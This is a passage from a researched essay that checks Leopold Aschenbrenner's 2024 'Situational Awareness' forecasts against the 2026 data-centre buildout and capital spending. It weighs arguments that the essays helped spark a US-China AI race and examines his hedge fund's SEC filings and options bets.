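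Local opposition has become a serious obstacle to building data centres. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data centers near you* cites a Gallup survey from March 2026 in which 71 per cent of American adults opposed building AI data centres in their area, and a Pew survey from that summer in which 54 per cent called data centres mostly bad for the environment, up from 39 per cent in January. Kiplinger's *Mapping the Mega Data Centers Powering the AI Revolution* reports that opposition and lawsuits have held up Stratos, a project in Utah that could eventually use 9 gigawatts, more electricity than the whole state uses now. Utah is one of the most reliably Republican states, and Aschenbrenner had thought America could build like no other country, "at least in red states".

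Elon Musk's Colossus 2 in Memphis shows that a determined company can build despite legal challenges. *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX’s 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center* (Skidmore, 2026) reports that civil-rights and environmental groups threatened in February to sue over 27 gas turbines that they said had no permits. Musk's company obtained a permit for 41 turbines across the state line in Mississippi. Campaigners appealed and filed a federal lawsuit, but state regulators upheld the permit in November.

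Gas turbines have also been scarce. Aschenbrenner thought developers could build an efficient gas plant in about two years and that finding enough turbines would be hard but feasible. By May 2026, Dubach reports, the wait for the largest turbines had reached six years. Dubach does credit Aschenbrenner with expecting companies to turn to gas despite their climate pledges, as Meta has done by ordering ten gas plants for its Hyperion site in Louisiana. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition*, which models the economics of data centres, supports his emphasis on electricity. It concludes that how quickly a site can get power matters most, although policymakers tend to focus on energy costs and tax incentives.

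### The one-gigawatt cluster

Epoch AI estimates that Musk's first Colossus site reached 100,000 H100-equivalents within three months of the essays' publication, matching the 2024 row of Aschenbrenner's table. That row was hardly a forecast, since Musk had been telling investors about the plan in May. The 2026 row is a better test because nobody had yet built anything close to the cluster it describes.

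Epoch AI estimates the size of data centres from satellite images, permits and company documents. The latest figures in its data-centre directory for the three largest operating sites compare with the forecast as follows.

| | Forecast for 2026 | Colossus 2 | New Carlisle | Stargate Abilene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | 1 gigawatt, including cooling | 1,246 megawatts, excluding cooling | 1,037 megawatts, excluding cooling | 824 megawatts, excluding cooling |
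| H100-equivalents | 1 million | 1.475 million | 818,000 | 1.019 million |
| Main users | One company | SpaceXAI, Anthropic and Cursor | Anthropic | OpenAI |

Cooling and other overheads usually add at least 20 per cent, so Abilene needs about 1 gigawatt in total and has almost exactly the computing power Aschenbrenner predicted. Colossus 2 has passed both figures. But Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) says that an estimate falls within a factor of 1.4 of the true power about 80 per cent of the time. On 6 November that ranking still listed Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts, behind New Carlisle. Skidmore adds that nobody outside the company knows how many of Musk's installed chips in the Memphis area have electricity.

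Aschenbrenner was also forecasting a training cluster, whereas Epoch AI measures whole sites, which can run many jobs at once. Three companies share Colossus 2, for example. A site can therefore have a million H100-equivalents without anyone having used them all to train one model.

Aschenbrenner's cost estimate of "tens of billions" was right, but it was so broad that it was hard to get wrong. The cost per unit of computing power is more revealing. He put the GPT-4 cluster at $500 million, or $50,000 per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimated that the site had cost $35.8 billion by June 2026, when it had 1.112 million H100-equivalents, or about $32,000 each. The cost per H100-equivalent has therefore fallen by roughly a third in four years, which means that the computing power each dollar buys has grown by about 12 per cent a year. Aschenbrenner's trillion-dollar cluster depends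 on it growing by about 35 per cent a year.

The later rows of the table look much less likely. Aschenbrenner's forecast implies that the record for computing power doubles about every seven months, as Epoch AI has observed since August 2024. But Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for electrical power has doubled only every ten months, partly because newer chips do more work with the same electricity. The largest site that Epoch AI expects by 2028, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, would have about 2.3 gigawatts before cooling, compared with Aschenbrenner's forecast of 10 gigawatts. Kiplinger's list of the largest sites expected in 2030, also based on Epoch AI's data, puts a Stargate campus in New Mexico first, with 5.1 million H100-equivalents. Aschenbrenner forecast 100 million. Companies could still start bigger projects or train one model across several sites,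 but they would have to begin soon.

### The money

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the capital spending of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Its comparison with their latest quarter suggests that the four companies spent about $250 billion in 2024. A Financial Times count put their total at $410 billion for 2025, and by late October 2026 they expected to spend $720 billion to $740 billion that year.

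These totals include warehouses and other things unrelated to AI, but Aschenbrenner's forecast of $500 billion worldwide was probably still too low. The companies would exceed it if they put just 70 per cent of their 2026 spending into AI. The totals also leave out Oracle, every Chinese company and SpaceX, which planned to invest $88.1 billion in 2026, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

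His forecast of $1 trillion for 2027 also looks reasonable. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports that Bank of America expects the largest data-centre operators to spend as much as $1.163 trillion. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies are likely to reach $1 trillion by themselves.

Reaching $2 trillion in 2028 would be harder. In the first nine months of 2026, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle spent $556.9 billion on capital investments but generated only $542.9 billion in cash, according to a Reuters analysis reported in Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026). It was the first such shortfall since 2011. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that companies' willingness to spend did not seem to be the limit. By autumn 2026, with AI shares falling, the companies also needed lenders and shareholders who were willing to fund them.

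Electricity use is also close to his forecast of 5 per cent of American production. Epoch AI's 99 sites could draw 20.4 gigawatts, including cooling. Data centres typically use 60 to 80 per cent of their capacity, so over a year these sites would use roughly 3 per cent of the electricity America produces. Epoch AI estimated in September that its database covered 44 per cent of the world's AI computing power, so the true share may be slightly above 5 per cent.

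### Predicting, justifying and causing the buildout

People often confuse the claim that Aschenbrenner predicted the buildout with the claims that he caused it or gave companies and officials language to justify it. Stock Alarm, which sells market alerts, describes the essays as "quietly steering trillion-dollar bets", citing as evidence how closely the spending resembles the curve he drew. But spending would resemble a good forecast even if nobody had read it, so the resemblance doesn't show that the essays influenced the spending.

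There is strong evidence that Aschenbrenner predicted the buildout, at least up to 2026. Dubach thinks anyone who read AMD's investor presentations and SemiAnalysis, a specialist publication on chips, could have made most of the individual forecasts. He thinks Aschenbrenner's contribution was to commit to dates and show how the trends would reinforce one another. That was fairly bold in 2024, when many people were mocking Altman's $7 trillion figure.

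There is some evidence that Aschenbrenner's language spread. On 25 July 2024, seven weeks after the essays came out, Sam Altman argued in the Washington Post that either democracies or authoritarian governments would control the future of AI. He called for better security at AI companies, many more data centres and power plants, and a coalition of friendly countries. All three are in the essays, and Altman ran OpenAI, which had dismissed Aschenbrenner. But Altman did not credit him. He had wanted trillions of dollars for infrastructure since at least February, and presenting it as a national security issue was an obvious way to get help from Washington.

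More recent examples are weaker. When the Tennessee Valley Authority connected Colossus 2 to its grid in late 2026, the utility said the project would "help the US lead in Super Intelligence". Aschenbrenner had also linked power plants to superintelligence, but by then Trump was frequently using the word "superintelligence", and a federally owned utility had good reason to copy him.

Companies also change their language to suit the audience. Fitzgerald found that neither Amazon nor Google used the word "superintelligence" when reporting their results in October 2026. Amazon's executives instead justified their budget with demand from businesses and the growth of the cloud division. Hale (2026), in *OpenAI wants to rebrand data centers as 'compute campuses'*, reports that OpenAI hoped the new name would win over the public. The essays' language seems to be more useful for persuading officials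 than for persuading shareholders or the public.

The claim that the essays caused the buildout has the least support. In theory, a vision of AGI can attract money. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) argues that grand promises about the distant future keep investors interested because nobody can disprove them in the present. That argument fits AGI better than the essays' table of clusters, which anyone can check every two years. The paper is also mainly about venture capital, while the largest companies paid for most of their data centres from the profits of established businesses.

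The pace of construction also does not show whether the essays had an effect. The record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, compared with every nine months for the leading supercomputers between 2019 and 2025. One would expect a faster pace if the essays had an effect, but the difference is small, and the first figure covers whole sites while the second covers individual systems. ChatGPT's success had also given companies a strong reason to build faster since late 2022.

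A statement from an executive crediting the essays with a decision to build would be much better evidence. Goldman (2026), in *Why Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI hedge fund is betting big on power companies*, describes the fund's infrastructure shares at length but does not attribute any company's spending to the essays. The analyst's reported advice during the DeepSeek sell-off affected only another fund's shareholdings, not spending on data centres.

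The closest connection Goldman reports is through Daniel Gross, one of the fund's first backers, who now helps to lead Meta Compute, the team responsible for the company's AI infrastructure. Meta expects to spend at least $135 billion on capital investments in 2026, so Gross has a say in one of the world's largest construction budgets. But he was already spending his own money on computing power in 2023, a year before Aschenbrenner published the essays, when he and Nat Friedman bought a cluster of about 2,500 H100 chips for start-ups they funded.

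## Arguments that the essays helped create the race they described

Aschenbrenner told American readers that a contest with China for superintelligence was coming and that their country had to win it. Several critics think such a forecast can help cause the race it predicts. If officials in Washington believe that Beijing is racing, they may start racing too, which gives Beijing a reason to do what they feared. On this view, Aschenbrenner could be partly responsible for the race he predicted.

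### How a forecast can start a race

A claim about a rival's intentions can come true because people act on it, just as a rumour that a sound bank is about to fail can bring the bank down when depositors rush to withdraw their money.

Suppose the United States and China must each decide whether to race to superintelligence or hold back. The table gives invented payoffs, with the American payoff first. Higher numbers are better.

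| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **US races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both countries do best if both hold back, because they avoid the cost and danger of a race. But a country that holds back while the other races gets the worst result, since its rival may end up dominant. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma.

If American officials think there is an 80 per cent chance that China will hold back, then holding back is worth 3.2 to them on average (0.8 × 4) and racing is worth 2.8 (0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 2), so they hold back. If a persuasive document then lowers their estimate to 50 per cent, holding back is worth 2 and racing 2.5, so they race. With these payoffs, they race whenever they put the chance below two-thirds.

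Nothing about China has changed so far, but its leaders see the new American programme and race as well, because holding back would now give them nothing. Each country ends up with a payoff of 2 instead of 4, and the document's prediction appears correct. This can happen even if the Chinese leaders never read the document, because they are responding to what the Americans did.

A document can also start a race by making victory look more valuable. Aschenbrenner wrote that countries with superintelligence would have "complete dominance" over those without it. If that claim persuaded American officials to value racing alone at 5 instead of 3, racing would be their best choice whatever China did. They would then face a prisoner's dilemma, and reassurances about China's intentions would not change their minds.

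### National threats and threats to humanity

Some of Aschenbrenner's critics explain the danger with securitisation theory, which the scholars Barry Buzan and Ole Wæver helped to develop. Securitisation means presenting an issue as a threat so grave that it justifies extraordinary measures. It succeeds when an audience accepts the claim and tolerates things it would normally reject, such as detention without trial. The facts matter, but they don't alone determine which dangers people treat this way. Many people would expect a country to retaliate if a neighbour's missile killed five of its people, but hardly anyone would expect it to bomb a neighbour's power station because smoke drifting across the border killed ten people a year.

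In a 2023 University of Toronto doctoral thesis, Nathan Sears studied ten attempts to get the great powers to treat something as a threat to all humanity. His cases included atomic energy, biological weapons, the ozone hole, climate change and AI. He found that the attempts failed when governments came to see the issue mainly as a matter of national survival. In the 1940s, the great powers feared losing a nuclear arms race more than they feared the weapons themselves. Efforts to protect the ozone layer and limit the spread of nuclear weapons did better, at least in part.

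In the summer of 2024, a critic in the AI safety community used Sears's contrast to argue that the essays made the world more dangerous. The critic counted 31 uses of "national security" and six of "humanity". Only one of the seven uses of "existential" clearly referred to the danger AI could pose to the human species, while three described a race with China. Aschenbrenner also wrote that he worried most about China or another adversary stealing an AI system on the verge of an intelligence explosion. The critic concluded that Aschenbrenner had presented China as the threat, whereas someone worried about all humanity would have named superintelligence itself.

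The critic argues that this framing rules out the safest options. Aschenbrenner dismissed a pause in a few words, but a pause might be easier to arrange if AGI was as expensive as he predicted, because few countries could afford to build it. If AGI cost even more, only a huge government project could pay for it, and governments would not fund one unless they were convinced that national survival was at stake. The essays could therefore bring AGI closer by winning political support for the spending. This part of the argument looks weaker now, since private companies have so far paid for a buildout about as large as he forecast.

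The critic also doubted that a government could race first and slow down later, because officials who believe that the nation's survival depends on AI will find it hard to give up a lead. The United States, for example, continued the Manhattan Project after it became clear that Germany would not build a bomb. But the critic thought an agreement on superintelligence might be easier to reach than one on atomic weapons had been. The Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, failed partly because the United States already had the bomb and the Soviet Union did not, whereas nobody has superintelligence yet.

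Sears's cases show a pattern but do not prove that the framing caused the failures. Hostility between the great powers may have produced both the talk of national survival and the refusal to cooperate, in which case different language would have changed little. The critic's word counts likewise show how Aschenbrenner presented the issue, not how readers responded. The critic conceded that it was unclear how seriously anyone outside the AI safety community took Aschenbrenner.

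### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argued in *The Manhattan Trap* that the premises used to justify a race to superintelligence should make anyone who believes them afraid to race. They accepted, for the sake of argument, that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and they assumed that governments understand this, act rationally and care most about survival.

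Katzke and Futerman start with the danger of war, which Brakel had also raised. Superintelligence would give a decisive advantage only if it could overcome a nuclear power's ability to retaliate. China and Russia would therefore see an American project as a threat to their existence. They might attack its data centres or chip factories before it succeeded, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, hoping to keep the war limited. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which countries that were falling behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

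They see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war:

- Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no race to win.
- It might keep the project secret, which would be very hard with such large data centres.
- Its rivals might think they could win, but only if the race was so close that nobody had time to spare for safety.

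A close race would also destroy the comfortable lead on which Aschenbrenner's plan depended.

Katzke and Futerman also argue that losing control of AI is more likely if the assumption of a decisive advantage is correct, though they do not estimate how likely. One country could pull far enough ahead only if AI improved extremely quickly, which would leave little time to develop ways of controlling it. A system that could overpower foreign armies would also be catastrophic for the country that built it if that country lost control of it.

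Even if the system obeyed its owners, the few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over other Americans as over foreign governments. Aschenbrenner hoped the country could rely on "the wisdom of the Framers", meaning the Constitution's checks and balances. Katzke and Futerman doubt these could restrain anyone with so much power, and think the public would find it especially hard to hold a project built quickly and in secret to account.

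They conclude that the United States and China face a trust dilemma. In their example, each country gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A country that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. (This reading assumes that their table lists the column player's payoff first.) With these payoffs, a country does better by holding back if the chance that its rival will also hold back is above one in nine.

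An agreement could therefore work without perfect inspections. Satellites can spot giant data centres, and Katzke and Futerman think whistleblowers and outside auditors could help. They see this as an advantage over most arms control, where inspectors checking for cheating may learn military secrets. But they concede that inspection would be harder if developers could train superintelligence across many sites or with far fewer chips.

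Katzke and Futerman's payoffs weaken the charge that the essays started a race. If leaders saw the dangers as clearly as Katzke and Futerman do, a document could persuade them to race only by convincing them that China was almost certain to. The charge is more plausible if leaders underestimate the dangers or overestimate the prize. A president who expected to win quickly and keep control of the technology might prefer racing alone to mutual restraint, and would then be in a prisoner's dilemma.

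Another of their examples shows how a modest change in belief could matter. Suppose American officials see a 10 per cent chance of losing control of their own superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if they hold back. They consider the two outcomes equally disastrous, so they go ahead despite the risk of human extinction. If they had put the chance of a Chinese system at 5 per cent, then by the same reasoning they would have stopped.

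Katzke and Futerman thought the argument for racing was gaining influence in American politics, and cited the USCC's recommendation, but wrote that it had "not yet significantly influenced US military and industrial policy". The dominant view in Washington was still that America should keep a general technological lead over China, which does not require a race to superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman named Dario Amodei and Sam Altman alongside Aschenbrenner as advocates of an American-led effort, so their account does not depend on the essays alone.

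### The race in 2026 and the role of hype

By the autumn of 2026, the idea of a race had taken hold in the United States, according to Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). The three risks are losing the race, starting a war and losing control of AI. They are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a rival would attack first, because leaders might dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and would hesitate to bomb a nuclear-armed country over computing that looked harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and they think a government might do so again if its rival's AI was visibly improving itself.

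Some critics doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the tight technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and China's public statements and behaviour do not clearly suggest that it is trying to get there first. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk, who concluded that the story of such a race was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They add that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies with an interest in the policies it supports. But they warn that China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold.

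That warning is about the future, and Rendall and colleagues point to evidence that even Washington has not fully acted on the idea of a race. It let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China, which a government determined to reach superintelligence first would probably not have done.

Belsunces Gonçalves describes a different kind of self-fulfilling forecast in his paper on "deep hype". He calls AGI a "sociotechnical fiction", an imagined technology that people discuss as if it were a fact and that guides what they fund, study and regulate. He argues that talk of an "AGI arms race" turns AI developers into strategic assets and justifies heavy investment, such as Stargate. Frightening predictions can help justify that investment as much as hopeful ones, because both make AGI seem urgent and inevitable.

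This could explain how race framing brings money and political protection to AI companies even if China never joins the race. But Belsunces Gonçalves does not measure how much any prediction changed investment or discuss Aschenbrenner. He also treats AGI as technically infeasible, a disputed claim that he does not prove. If AGI is feasible, some of what he calls hype may be a reasonable response to technical progress.

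### The case for Aschenbrenner

The United States and China already saw each other as rivals before the essays appeared, and the chip controls of 2022 had given Chinese leaders plenty of evidence of American hostility if they wanted it. Aschenbrenner may still have made the contest seem more urgent or fixed attention on superintelligence.

Two readers of the securitisation critique disagreed about whether the essays were only a warning or could also help create the danger they described. One agreed with many of Aschenbrenner's forecasts and was using something like them as the main scenario in his own planning, but he thought the essays read as if they had been written to make a story come true. He objected to the talk of a small, well-informed elite and to the claim that a particular political outcome was inevitable. The other replied that these were factual claims, and that there was nothing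 wrong with making them if they were true.

That defence works better for the forecasts of AI progress than for the government project. Projecting a trend does not by itself make computers improve faster, although it may lead investors to spend more. Whether Washington sets up a project depends directly on what people there come to believe, and Aschenbrenner was trying to influence them.

His defenders can also say that leaving the government unprepared would be dangerous. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites RAND research suggesting that, without government help, AI companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing their models. This supports one of Aschenbrenner's main demands. If China could copy the best American model, an American decision to slow down would achieve much less.

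Hastings-Woodhouse does not say whether the United States should have a central AGI project, and she warns that a careless one could do more harm than having none. If there is one, she wants a board of technical experts with the legal power to stop it from training new models. She also wants a protected way for staff to dissent, research on how to verify international agreements, and leaders willing to abandon the race if they find they cannot build AGI safely. Under her proposals, a government could prepare for AGI without committing to building it first.

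Aschenbrenner asked for safety as well as speed. One of his three principles of "AGI realism" was that "we must not screw it up", and he wanted a lead over China partly to make time for safety work. He argued that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver" because the United States could use some of it to work on controlling AI during the intelligence explosion, then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. A country only weeks ahead would lose its lead if it stopped for six months.

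Rendall and colleagues reply that this plan relies on too many assumptions. China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking. The United States would then have to intimidate the Chinese government into accepting its terms, or overthrow it without unacceptable losses. American leaders would also have to want to use their lead to improve safety, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign that the Trump administration would. A lead could still help, but only if the government were willing to use it for safety, and the fear of China that would justify the race would also make officials reluctant to slow down.

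### Effective altruists and their share of the blame

The USCC's call for a Manhattan Project for AI led some effective altruists to ask whether their movement had helped cause it. Larks posted *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (2024) on the movement's online forum the day the commission reported. One commenter said they had spent all day crying about it, thought the movement had contributed, and hoped other people would not "pay for our sins".

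Another commenter thought Aschenbrenner had probably influenced the commission, but asked whether effective altruists had caused him to write his chapter on China the way he did. As far as this commenter knew, the consensus in the movement was against starting a war between great powers. Someone replied that he probably would not have written the essays without the movement's ideas and his mentors in it. The commenter accepted this but did not think it made everyone in the movement responsible. The commenter argued that there would have been no atomic bomb without the physicists of the 1930s, but that it was unclear whether better ethical norms among them would have prevented it.

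A broader accusation was that AI safety advocates had spent years telling people that superintelligence was near and immensely powerful, so they should not be surprised if some listeners ignored the warnings and tried to build it first. One respondent asked, "Should I lie to people?" and pointed out that many people in the field had kept quiet. The respondent thought this had done little good, because AI's power would become obvious anyway.

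Others blamed the movement's support for export controls. One commenter called the controls a declaration of hostility that was enough to start an arms race, because they separate the two economies and leave each country with less to lose. Another had opposed the controls from the start and disliked that effective altruists celebrated them as a success. If these commenters are right, the movement was helping to cause a race well before Aschenbrenner published.

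The argument assumed that the essays had influenced the commission, but there is very little evidence that they did. It also implies, though nobody in the discussion said so, that the more the movement had already done to spread the idea that superintelligence was close and would bring enormous power, the less difference the essays are likely to have made.

### How much of the chain has evidence

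The essays helped create a race only if they made American officials more convinced that China was racing, or more eager to win, and if those officials then acted differently and China responded. Aschenbrenner promoted the idea of a race, and others in Washington later used similar language, but no official has said that the essays changed his or her estimate of China's intentions. Aaronson's expectation that somebody in national security would read them and act is only a guess. Jacob Helberg of the USCC was calling for American dominance in technology before the essays came out.

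Evidence that Washington acted on the idea is mixed. Trump talks about winning, but he has not set up a state AGI project and has allowed sales of advanced chips to China. Other causes, including DeepSeek's success and lobbying by AI companies, could explain the tougher language without the essays.

There is least evidence for a Chinese response. Luong's research for the USCC found that China was concentrating on spreading cheap models. However, Rendall and colleagues cite an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence. That talk could be an early reaction to American ambitions, but it could also come from Chinese researchers seeing for themselves how quickly AI is improving.

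Neither Katzke and Futerman nor Rendall and colleagues quote any Chinese official or researcher on the essays. Katzke and Futerman cite studies of Chinese military strategists, who think stability between nuclear powers depends on each side remaining vulnerable to the other. Strategists who hold that view would have reason to fear an American superintelligence project whether or not they had heard of Aschenbrenner. To attribute their reaction to him, a historian would need evidence such as a Chinese planning document that cited American calls for a Manhattan Project as a reason for China to start its own.

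## What the hedge fund's holdings show about belief in the forecast

An investor who acts on a forecast of AGI can lose money if it is wrong, so the investment is stronger evidence of what the investor believes than the forecast alone. Aschenbrenner's fund, Situational Awareness LP, has made billions of dollars' worth of AI-related bets. Whether they show that he believes AGI will arrive by about 2027 depends on whose money he was risking and whether the bets could have paid off without AGI.

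### How the fund began

The firm was created in Delaware on 6 May 2024, according to a register of legal entities cited by kiankyars (2026), a blogger who pieced together the firm's history from public records. That was the month after OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner and four weeks before he published the essays. Goldman reports that some former colleagues suspected he had laid the groundwork for the firm while still at OpenAI. The date doesn't settle this, since anyone can register a Delaware company in a few days, but it shows that he already had an investment firm when he told readers that AGI was nowhere near "fully priced in".

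Patrick and John Collison, Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross provided most or all of the fund's starting money, which *Every Position in Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* (Manuel, 2026) puts at roughly $225 million. Carl Shulman, the research director, previously worked at Clarium Capital, technology investor Peter Thiel's hedge fund.

The main fund first reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, on 23 September 2024. It asked for at least $5 million from each investor and made its first sale on 1 November. By December, a separate vehicle with a similar name had raised $25 million from 32 people, an average of about $780,000 each, though kiankyars could not establish exactly how it was connected to the main fund.

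A spokesperson told Goldman that Aschenbrenner "has almost all of his net worth invested in the fund". The German article *Vom KI-Nostradamus zum Notverkauf an Citadel* reports that Aschenbrenner repeated in a July 2026 letter to investors that his own capital was in it. Outsiders cannot check the proportion because he has not published his net worth.

### What the filings disclose

Three kinds of SEC filing supply most of what the public knows about the fund, and each leaves out something important.

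The main fund's March 2026 Form D, a notice of a private sale of securities, shows that the fund had sold $1.76 billion of interests to 93 investors. The form does not name the investors or disclose what the fund bought with the money or how well it did.

Form ADV, an investment adviser's registration document, covers the adviser's owners, auditor and gross assets, which include anything bought with borrowed money. It does not list investments or returns. The version dated 30 March 2026 reports gross assets of $9.28 billion. Most of the difference between that figure and the $1.76 billion from investors must be gains and borrowing, but the form does not separate the two. It also reports that Aschenbrenner owned between half and three-quarters of the advisory firm, and Shulman between a quarter and a half.

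Form 13F lists a manager's holdings of US-listed shares at the end of each quarter. Managers who control at least $100 million of these shares must file it within 45 days. The form leaves out private companies, shares listed only abroad, most bonds, cash, and swaps (private contracts whose payouts depend on a share's price).

Goldman wrote in both her articles on the fund that 13Fs also leave out derivatives, which include options. This is a common mistake, and her own profile contradicts it by citing $459 million of Intel options from one of the fund's 13Fs. According to the SEC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Form 13F* (2026), managers report the listed options they have bought, whether calls, which give the right to buy a share at a fixed price, or puts, which give the right to sell one. They do not report options they have sold to others, or short sales, in which an investor sells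 borrowed shares and hopes to buy them back for less.

A 13F can show a bet against a company if the manager bought puts, but not if the manager sold the shares short. Aschenbrenner's bets against chip companies in early 2026 were visible because he used puts, while his short sales of software shares did not appear.

The fund's 13F for the end of 2025 lists $3.91 billion of shares that it owned, or 42 per cent of its $9.28 billion of gross assets. kiankyars concludes that about 60 per cent of the fund was visible, but that estimate uses the filing's full total of $5.52 billion, which includes $1.6 billion for shares that the fund had options on and did not own.

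### Holdings from late 2024 to mid-2026

The table separates the shares the fund owned from the notional value of its options, which is the value of the shares those options cover. The 2024 and 2025 figures come from kiankyars, the March 2026 figures from Manuel and the tracking site behind *Situational Awareness Partners LP*, and the June figures from HoldingsIntel's *Situational Awareness LP*.

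| End of | Total reported ($bn) | Shares | Calls (notional) | Puts (notional) | Largest line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | Marvell shares |
| March 2025 | 1.01 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0 | Intel calls |
| June 2025 | 2.12 | 1.10 | 0.45 | 0.57 | Puts on a chip-industry fund |
| September 2025 | 4.14 | 2.24 | 1.01 | 0.89 | Intel calls |
| December 2025 | 5.52 | 3.91 | 1.59 | 0.01 | Bloom Energy shares |
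| March 2026 | 13.68 | 3.86 | 1.36 | 8.46 | Puts on a chip-industry fund |
| June 2026 | 20.24 | 20.24 | 0 | 0 | SanDisk shares |

The first list had six companies. Three of them, Vistra, Talen and Constellation, produce electricity and made up 43 per cent of the total, which fitted the essays' emphasis on electricity. Vertiv and Modine sell cooling equipment, and Marvell designs chips.

In early 2025 the fund bought calls on 20.2 million Intel shares, and it held calls on the same number until at least the end of the year. Their notional value rose from $460 million to $747 million. Intel's shares climbed after the federal government invested in the company and Nvidia followed with $5 billion, so the bet did well partly because of a political decision.

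By September 2025 the fund was concentrating on companies that house AI chips, including CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, and Core Scientific and IREN. The last two had built their sites to run computers day and night mining bitcoin, so they already had the power connections that AI companies wanted. The fund sold its last Vistra shares before the end of the year and put far more into Bloom Energy, whose fuel cells generate electricity at the data centre itself. Over the next six months it moved heavily into memory and storage. In June 2026 SanDisk and Micron made up more than half of its reported holdings.

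kiankyars interprets all this as a search for bottlenecks, first in power and then in sites, optical parts and storage. That is a fair description, but the fund also traded quickly. HoldingsIntel calculates that it kept a position for an average of two quarters. Someone who believed that AGI was coming in 2027 might trade like this, and so might someone who had noticed which AI shares were rising.

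The fund's trades in Core Scientific are known in more detail, because an investor that owns more than 5 per cent of a listed company may have to file a Schedule 13D with details of its trades. The fund disclosed a stake of 5.8 per cent on 19 August 2025. The next day it sold 1.6 million shares, and from 9 September it bought again until it owned 9.4 per cent. CoreWeave had agreed in July to buy Core Scientific, so the fund may have been betting partly on the terms of the takeover.

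The fund's most direct investment in AGI, a stake in Anthropic, never appeared in a 13F. The fund joined Anthropic's Series H round in May 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness unwinds hedge fund with up to $24B*, and in July German press reports valued the stake at $3.5 billion to $5 billion. The fund also backed the chip start-up MatX, The Straits Times reports. Two months before the Anthropic round, Goldman had inferred from the 13Fs that Aschenbrenner preferred electricity and computing capacity to model builders such as Anthropic. Her inference was reasonable, but a list of public holdings can easily mislead.

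### The $13.68 billion filing

The fund's 13F for the first quarter of 2026 attracted more attention than any of its others. The fund submitted it on the evening of Friday 15 May, and investors speculated about its contents all weekend until the SEC published it on Monday. Manuel wrote that Aschenbrenner had "more than doubled the size of his book" to $13.68 billion in three months.

The value of the fund's disclosed shares fell slightly, from $3.91 billion to $3.86 billion. The entire increase in its reported holdings came from $8.46 billion of puts, which SEC rules required it to report at notional value.

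The Nvidia puts show how far the reported value can differ from the money invested. They covered 8,992,300 shares, which Manuel's table mislabels as contracts (a standard contract covers 100 shares). At Nvidia's share price of about $174, the fund reported the puts at $1.57 billion. It paid only a premium, which a 13F leaves out. If the premium was $10 a share, to take a made-up figure, the puts cost about $90 million, which was also the most the fund could lose on them.

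The profit depended on terms that the form also leaves out. Suppose Nvidia had fallen by 20 per cent, to about $140, by the time the puts expired. Puts that let the fund sell at $174 would have been worth about $35 a share, or $314 million in all, while puts that let it sell at $120 would have expired worthless. The form would have listed either position at $1.57 billion.

The $13.68 billion is even less meaningful, because it combines the value of shares the fund owned with the value of shares on which it held calls, which can profit if the price rises, and puts, which can profit if it falls. Arkolith, a data company, avoids this problem by listing the three separately.

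Some websites also counted the portfolio twice. The main fund, Situational Awareness Partners LP, reported the same $13.68 billion alongside its adviser. One tracker, *Situational Awareness Partners Lp Portfolio Stock Holdings*, lists the fund as holding 12,970,816 shares of Bloom Energy, exactly twice the number in the filing.

### A hedge or a bet against chips

About 87 per cent of the puts by notional value were on chipmakers, their suppliers or a fund that holds their shares. The largest of the rest, worth $1.07 billion, was on the cloud and software company Oracle. Many observers took the puts as a sign that Aschenbrenner had turned against the AI boom. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s Q1 2026 13F* (2026) called them an "$8.5B Bet Against AI Chips", and the analyst Josh Kale wrote on X that "he may have just called the top".

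Others saw the puts as a hedge, a position that gains when the rest of a portfolio loses. The fund still owned almost $4 billion of shares in companies such as Bloom Energy, SanDisk and CoreWeave. Those shares would probably fall in a general sell-off of AI stocks, while puts on Nvidia would pay out. An analysis by Anthropic's model Claude in Situational Awareness LP 13F tracker's *New Situational Awareness LP 13F filing* (2026) concluded that the fund had kept its general view of AI but had become "more explicitly hedged or asymmetric".

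The two positions may also have been a single bet on relative prices. Manuel suggests that Aschenbrenner thought chip shares already reflected the expected spending on AI, while shares in power and hosting companies did not. In that case, he could profit even if both groups rose, as long as his gains on the power and hosting shares exceeded the cost of the puts.

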